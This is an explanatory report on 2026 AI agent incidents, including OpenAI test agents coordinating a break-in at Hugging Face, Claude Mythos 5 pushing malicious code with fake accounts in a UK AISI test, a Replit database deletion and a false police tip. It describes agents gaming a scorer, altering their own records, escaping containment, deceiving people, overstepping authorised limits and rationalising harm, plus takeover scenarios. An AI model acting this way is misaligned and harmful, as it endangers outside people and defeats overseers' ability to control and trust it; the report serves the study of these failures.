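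The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and Wijk and colleagues believe they could have got a perfect score by submitting those flags. But the agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it and went to Hugging Face looking for clues about it.

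On 10 July an agent found login credentials that someone had exposed on the public internet and that worked for Hugging Face accounts. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message channel for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

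OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers that processed datasets for the live website, downloaded four private collections of code, and copied credentials and some private data. They also proposed a change to the company's code, but it never reached the live product. The harm to Hugging Face was mainly the loss of secrecy of its code, keys and data.

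Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. KQED notes that it did this on its own, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its test. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and a day after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems.

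### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or computing resources | 66 |
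| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% mainly to get solutions or records. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. Both reports describe reward hacking, but the investigators' version fits the circumstances better, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they could calculate the flags without help. However, the investigators didn't have time to check the labels behind these percentages in detail, and an agent might have wanted old records for either purpose.

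Many agents had no clear plan. The first one to run commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that logs of earlier attempts, even failed ones, "could have novel exploration."

### Why they joined although it was out of bounds

The agents often recognised that nobody had authorised the attack. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided that restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines would be an ethical risk, but kept using the stolen credentials.

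Agents usually joined the attack because it might help everyone on the channel cheat, and because they tended to help each other. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task. Their sacrifice was often smaller than it seems, because many of them had already seen the calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One agent that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents had been urging it to go ahead.

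Training may explain the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. The model also used unofficial channels in some training runs.

### How training may have taught it

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour it later saw in the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the hidden original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time there, and the training process rewarded that too.

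Both kinds of behaviour became more common during training. In one training run that OpenAI checked, agents made unauthorised contact with each other at a fairly constant rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistence helps an agent continue long jobs after setbacks, but on an impossible task a persistent agent eventually has only dishonest methods left to try. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message channel the longer they were allowed to reason. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

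OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence, and messages that drew other agents in. None of these was rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence" of these factors, but the combination resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents.

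### Five wrong expectations

When the investigation started, OpenAI had already announced the break-in, so Cotra knew that it had happened. She nevertheless wrote afterwards that she had been very wrong about five things:

1. **Scale.** She had assumed that a few agents got out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. In fact, 1,200 separate agents had found each other.
2. **Messages.** She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, and thought this might be a garbled description of something ordinary. The agents had used several channels, and the main one held more than 70,000 messages and files.
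3. **Aim.** She had expected the agents to be stealing answers, but most wanted to know how the test was scored.
4. **Sacrifice.** She had not expected agents to risk their own tasks to get information for the others.
5. **Records.** Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small alterations that worked.

This is good evidence of surprise because Cotra studies such behaviour for a living. METR had also considered rogue deployments in its May report. Some people at OpenAI should have been less surprised, at least by the messages.

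### The warnings OpenAI had

According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left the first message on the shared server on 12 May, when it couldn't get a file it needed: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and going online without permission.

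On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, and they saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Staff then discovered the takeover, replaced the server with a rebuilt one, and blocked the route the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight an agent was on the internet again.

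The break-in was unforeseen, but much of it was foreseeable. By 7 July, anyone who knew this history should have expected agents in the same test to try to get out again. Hugging Face was not an entirely new target either, since in May agents had found exposed credentials for it and used them to create pages on its site. The agents' coordination was harder to predict, because hundreds of them organised themselves and most joined an attack within hours.

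The trouble arose partly because different people at OpenAI knew different parts of the history. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message channel or understand its importance when they restarted the tests. Like Knight Capital, whose staff had overlooked warnings, OpenAI had early signals that it concedes could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

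### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices it calls risky. It also says poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

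Bonta also objected to blaming the agents, saying, "The people who create and operate these machines need to accept the responsibility" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A public interest law nonprofit has filed a separate suit arguing that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

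Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI then refused to give details. If many of these cases happened before July and involved agents escaping their test environments, they would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. The total alone can't establish that, because it could include minor or later cases.

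Boone reports that the complaint also cites two disclosures OpenAI made in the autumn. The first was that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. The second was a finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, which supports the general claim that smarter machines cause more unexpected harm. But OpenAI published both after the attack, so they are weak evidence of what it should have expected in July.

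OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. His first point may help the state's case, because if every lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it in its own tests.

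### What each factor contributed

**Capability.** The agents found flaws in the shared server that its maker did not know about. An agent had tried and failed to reach the internet through the server on 8 May, so weaker agents might never have reached it. Other steps took much less skill. The agents could leave messages using only their ordinary permission to install software, and the Hugging Face credentials were public. The agents were also not capable enough to understand how OpenAI would grade them. If they had known, they could have submitted the calculated flags on the first night, and the only harm would have been some false test scores.

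The main evidence that persistence played a part is that agents were more likely to join the channel when they had longer to reason, and that most of the tasks they discussed there were unsolved. Nearly all the attackers ran on the research model, but most of the agents in the test may have run on it too, so this doesn't show that the model was more likely to attack. If it was, that would suggest that its training mattered more than its size, since it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol.

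If each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into another company (an invented figure), a single agent would almost certainly fail, but there would be a 70% chance that at least one in a group of 1,200 would succeed. Probably only one or two would get in if the agents couldn't communicate, but if they shared a channel, the rest could follow. At Hugging Face, the share of agents on the channel taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on the company's server. Wijk and colleagues also think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Some of the group's experiments worked only because one agent could ruin its own run and leave the results for others.

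**Reduced safeguards.** After the attack, OpenAI reran the test on its models with the agent software and standing instructions from its public products. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This is the most direct evidence for any of the factors because it comes from experiments, but OpenAI ran them itself and already knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the break-in, since a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven and a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

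The agents were weakly isolated. They could reach a shared server, which they used to find each other and get onto the internet. OpenAI has since removed that server from the environments where agents run. It also says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI could not have measured its models' full hacking ability with filters blocking the hacking, so the test's safety depended on containment. The agents' skill and persistence made the break-in possible, but the same agents would not have harmed Hugging Face if the test had been properly sealed. They could still have surprised OpenAI, as AlphaGo surprised its makers.

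### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company on seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's safeguards. It also did not cover whether agents had behaved like this more widely, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

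They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about editing and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

The amount of material was a bigger problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no outright lies from these agents, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any.

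The main sequence of events is still well supported. The investigators had the original messages and could trace most of them to the agents that wrote them, and Hugging Face had independently found the intrusion. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence for them relies more on one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning.

### A step towards takeover, or a test that got out of hand

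Cotra thinks the incident was a major warning. Compared with the reward hacking researchers knew of six months earlier, she wrote, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is her personal judgement of how far behaviour had moved, not a probability. She expects that by early 2027, about six months after the report, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. If they did, they could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might gradually gain control of it, and later of governments and armies that had come to depend on its models.

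The other reading is that the agents were trying to finish a test, and that OpenAI had contained them badly. Nearly all of them joined the attack to get something that might help them pass. The agent that had sent out so many assignments seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search there found no connection to the test. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some agents waited for the service to come back. The agents tried to alter records to fool an automated scorer, and there is no sign that they were hiding from people. Cotra accepts that the agents made little effort to be secretive, but she thinks they could easily have been secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

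The second reading explains the attack better, but not everything the agents did. Some worked on problems whose solutions could help only other agents, or passed on their notes as their runs ended. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the shared server. This didn't require any agent to have a long-term plan.

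METR said in May that agents could not hide a large operation, but this applied only to a company actively looking for one. In July OpenAI wasn't looking closely enough, and 1,200 agents worked together for days before anyone there understood what they were doing. Cotra's forecast depends on whether future agents will keep pursuing a shared goal after their tasks end. Better isolation would reduce the danger whether or not she is right, but fixing the impossible tasks would help much less if she is.

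## Claude's attack on a real software project in a British government test

OpenAI's agents often recognised that nobody had authorised their attack, and most of them joined it anyway. This counts against one objection to the claim that smarter, more autonomous machines cause more unexpected harm, which is that a machine clever enough to do great harm would also know that we did not want it. Later the same month, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, went wrong in a similar way. AISI then ran experiments comparing what a model could recognise with what it did.

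### Would a clever machine know better?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He was answering stories such as the one in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everyone into paper clips. Pinker thinks such stories require a machine brilliant enough to outwit humanity but too stupid to understand a simple request. He regards understanding what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, not as a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. He also doubts that people able to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it.

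This is a good argument against some of the older warnings. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, a language model can recognise what people want, and a more capable one is usually better at interpreting vague requests. If most unforeseen harm came from misunderstanding, smarter machines would cause less of it.

The usual reply is that a machine can understand a wish without being moved by it. A con artist knows that the victim wants to keep their savings, and uses that knowledge to take them. Similarly, a machine might predict exactly what its makers would object to and still choose whatever finishes its task. Pinker accepts part of this reply. In the same book he argues that intelligence doesn't supply goals, so a smart machine need not want power. By the same reasoning, it need not want to please us.

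Pinker could answer that developers train their models to do what people want, so understanding and conduct should improve together. Whether they do has to be checked in particular machines. OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could recognise that the cheating was unwanted. That cheating affected only test scores, while AISI's case involved a stranger.

### What Mythos 5 did

UK AISI measures how well models can hack by setting them challenges on simulated networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one such challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, as OpenAI had in its test. It did not specifically tell the agents not to deceive people or use the open internet. Until then, it had not been clear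 to AISI that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend, needed such an instruction.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

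XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then inferred that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it, and tried to put the code back in.

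The maintainer refused. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this had depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

Some of the causes were the same as at OpenAI. In a number of runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the use of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 got these instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in 7. But impossible tasks can't be the full explanation, because in some runs it targeted outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

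AISI had not anticipated anything this severe. Anthropic had little warning either, since it had found Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, in pre-release tests. Still, some of the harm Mythos 5 attempted was foreseeable. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

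### Telling the model that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were invented, Pinker's objection still holds, because the model made a mistake that a better one might avoid. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces an investigation of how alignment failures contributed to the incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments.

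A model can't process the whole of a long job at once, so the software around it periodically has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, changing "personas" to "people", for example, and then added up to 16 clarifications. One was that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and another was that the attack would have consequences for real people.

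They then restarted the model from each edited summary and let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they used each edited summary to ask the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. For each model, they ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

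After about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate was 95% likely to be above about 89%. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They then added a section ordering the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

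So a direct order mostly stopped the attacks, although the facts alone had not. This is useful to people who write instructions, but it does little to prevent unforeseen harm, because people can forbid only what they have thought of. For everything else, they depend on the model to notice that an action would hurt someone and to stop for that reason. The three remaining attacks may make Mythos 5 look more defiant than it is, because the order appeared in a summary of earlier work, while such orders usually come from the developer or the user.

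### How it explained the harm away

In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. This change didn't come from the evidence it saw. The researchers had Opus 5 grade the responses Mythos 5 received, and Opus 5 judged them to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

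The researchers collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026. It also argued that a proper contest would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the contest.

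That last argument is the most damaging to Pinker's position. Mythos 5 started from the correct moral premise that nobody would want it to attack a stranger, and inferred from this that it wasn't attacking one.

All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the model was allowed to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 did it more than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of capability doesn't explain it. The researchers suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks also rewards beliefs that make finishing them seem acceptable, but they didn't have access to the training details that could confirm this.

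A defender of Pinker could fairly reply that a direct question prompts a model to think about harm, while the task does not. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The experiments therefore show that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, but not that it had recognised it when it acted. A model's answers and written reasoning are also uncertain evidence of what drives it. But Pinker's objection holds only if a machine consults its understanding before it acts, because nobody is there to ask it the right question when it works alone.

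### Older and newer models

The same researchers tested whether the incident was a one-off by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts on the official target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasoning of models that stopped short of doing so.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
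|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

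The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a version that was better at hacking but otherwise the same might well have gone ahead. Greater skill seems to explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more room. These results support the claim that capability increases unforeseen harm, because a lack of skill had been preventing attacks.

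The Claude models that came after Mythos 5 are evidence against the idea that smarter machines cause more unexpected harm. They attacked in 1% of runs or fewer and mostly gave the right reason for stopping. But in replays of the real incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that a real person would be harmed. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The replays may be harder because they start in the middle of an attack. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising harm early made attacks less common, but models that had begun attacking almost never stopped.

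By contrast, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32%, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September.

### Better behaviour, or awareness of a test

The newer Claude models also suspected that someone was testing them much more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The later models generally didn't attack when they suspected a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

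The distortion could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of the simulated runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 1%. In real work that gave it no cause for suspicion, the rate would be 20%, twenty times what they measured.

GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate how freely it would attack on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. AISI left it out of the main replay results for this reason. But Mythos 5 had also confidently misidentified a real person as fake, and the researchers recommend that testers treat an attack as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings a simulation. That seems right, at least until models get better at distinguishing simulations from reality.

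Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's analysis, called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic also read the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its task, and that in six of them the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. AISI had written in August that no agent attacked its systems, which is consistent with this report only if AISI did not count the evaluation computer among those systems.

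Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they compared, and both saw far less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the drop, whereas AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they knew they were being watched. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. The two teams counted different things in different scenarios, but a hundredfold gap is a reason not to assume that either rate applies to real work.

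Anthropic knows how it trained the models and AISI does not, but Anthropic also sells them. The two explanations are compatible, since better training could teach a model restraint while greater capability makes it quicker to spot a test. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### What remains of the objection

Mythos 5 needed only a few plain facts to work out what people wanted, which supports Pinker's view that a capable model can do this. But if he thought this would be enough, he was wrong. The reply from indifference still doesn't show that smarter machines must behave worse. Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in any of these experiments, and even on AISI's cautious reading, some of that may be real improvement. OpenAI's models got worse over the same months, so the difference probably comes from how developers train their models and not from capability alone.

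His other point, that sensible people test a machine before they trust it, needs amending, because AISI's test is what exposed the maintainer to the machine. Without internet access, the same model could not have harmed anyone outside AISI. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of them around the start of October.

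Requiring a person to approve each step would probably have stopped Mythos 5 too, but that depends on what the person looks at. In a separate incident during one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions seem justified, and according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged them. The people who stopped the attack on GitHub had also received plausible explanations, but they had looked at the code too.

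## AI agents in everyday use: deleted data, false reports and incident counts

The tests at OpenAI and AISI were unusual because the testers had asked the models to hack and switched off the filters meant to prevent it. Most agents do ordinary work, such as writing software or filling in forms. People have reported many accidents with these agents since 2025, but it is hard to tell whether the agents are getting more dangerous or people are just using them more.

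### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a website where an agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's live database of business contacts, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it. Lemkin also reported that the agent had made up test results and filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

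The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty result. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. It is better established that the agent could delete everything in the live app's database. The freeze existed only as words in its instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating live databases from the copies that agents work on, and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

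The damage required little capability, since a one-line script with the same access could have done it. A smarter agent might have realised that an empty result was no reason to change the database. Lemkin could have stopped the command if it had needed his approval and he had understood it, but people use Replit so that they don't have to read code. Separating the databases protects the data even if both the agent and the user make a mistake.

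Similar accidents continued with other products. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. A user asked Google's Antigravity to clear a cache of temporary files, and it wiped the user's whole drive, including years of photographs, without asking for confirmation.

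### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models shouldn't have taken. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction that required a token or a fee to access data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on which pages they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

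In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved killing, filled in the tip form, and claimed to remember "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

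The police website marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of it when the company told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

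Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the false tip, because nothing was blocking the model. When told to make up a task, it invented a witness. A much weaker program could have typed the same sentences into a public form, so capability did not cause this harm. The missing safeguard was a check on each form before it was submitted. The harm was also foreseeable, because an agent sent to random web pages was likely to find some forms that real people read.

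### What the incident counts measure

Mawson's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. They include unauthorised deletions of files and databases, break-ins, financial transactions, and interference by agents with the controls for shutting them down. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026 alone, nearly double the June figure.

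The larger figure comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from AISI. It was the basis for an August article in *The Guardian*, "Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control". Shaffer Shane and colleagues explain how the Observatory counted incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026:

1. It searched the social network X for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting deception or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
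2. A cheap language model threw out the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from the text and screenshots, and 895 scored at least 5 out of 9.
4. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user doesn't want, but their count also includes agents that disobeyed openly. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or fairly minor behaviour. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used free software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

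The scoring seems reasonable. On a sample of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than two reviewers agreed with each other. A bigger weakness is that the count includes only incidents that someone noticed and chose to post about on X, so it misses mistakes that agents hide well.

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, which ended in mid-March, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming in general probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But the July figure of more than 300 is close to the March figure. If the Observatory was still counting in the same way, incidents had fallen by nearly half by June and then returned to about their earlier level. Users also had more reason to notice and report strange behaviour in July, because OpenAI disclosed the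 Hugging Face attack on 21 July and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins nine days later, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts.

AI companies can search their own records for incidents instead of waiting for people to post about them. In September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of suspected incidents. Most of these suspicions may prove unfounded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, all of which the company already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

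Even the unit of counting is unclear. Mawson mentions that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside websites. A database could reasonably count these as one incident or 53. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* has stricter rules than a search of social media. It requires a source for every event and records whether a safeguard existed and whether anyone was harmed, but it also includes events in which an agent was attacked. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reports omit information needed to find the cause, such as what the user had asked for. Without that information, nobody can work out whether a weaker or more closely supervised agent would have done the same.

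Percentages of incidents can mislead too. In MIT's classification of reports from another collection, the AI Incident Database, the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This does not necessarily mean that better machines were failing less, because the mix of incidents has changed. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, and a growing share involve fraud. If 60 of 100 incidents in one year come from incapable machines, and 80 of 400 do in a later year, the share falls from 60% to 20% even though there are more such failures.

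### From counts to rates

An incident count can show that agents are getting worse only if it rises faster than their use. The Observatory's count rose 4.9-fold in about 120 days, doubling roughly every seven and a half weeks. If the use of agents grew just as fast, that could account for the whole increase without any change in the agents.

Nobody publishes total figures for agent use, but the growth of individual products suggests that increased use could explain the rise in incidents. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that the number of people using Claude Code each week had doubled since 1 January, in about six weeks. Growth at that rate for the whole 120 days would have multiplied use by about seven, which is more than enough to account for the rise, even before allowing for users who run more agents or give them longer tasks. But Claude Code is only one product, and its user numbers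 may have grown more slowly before January.

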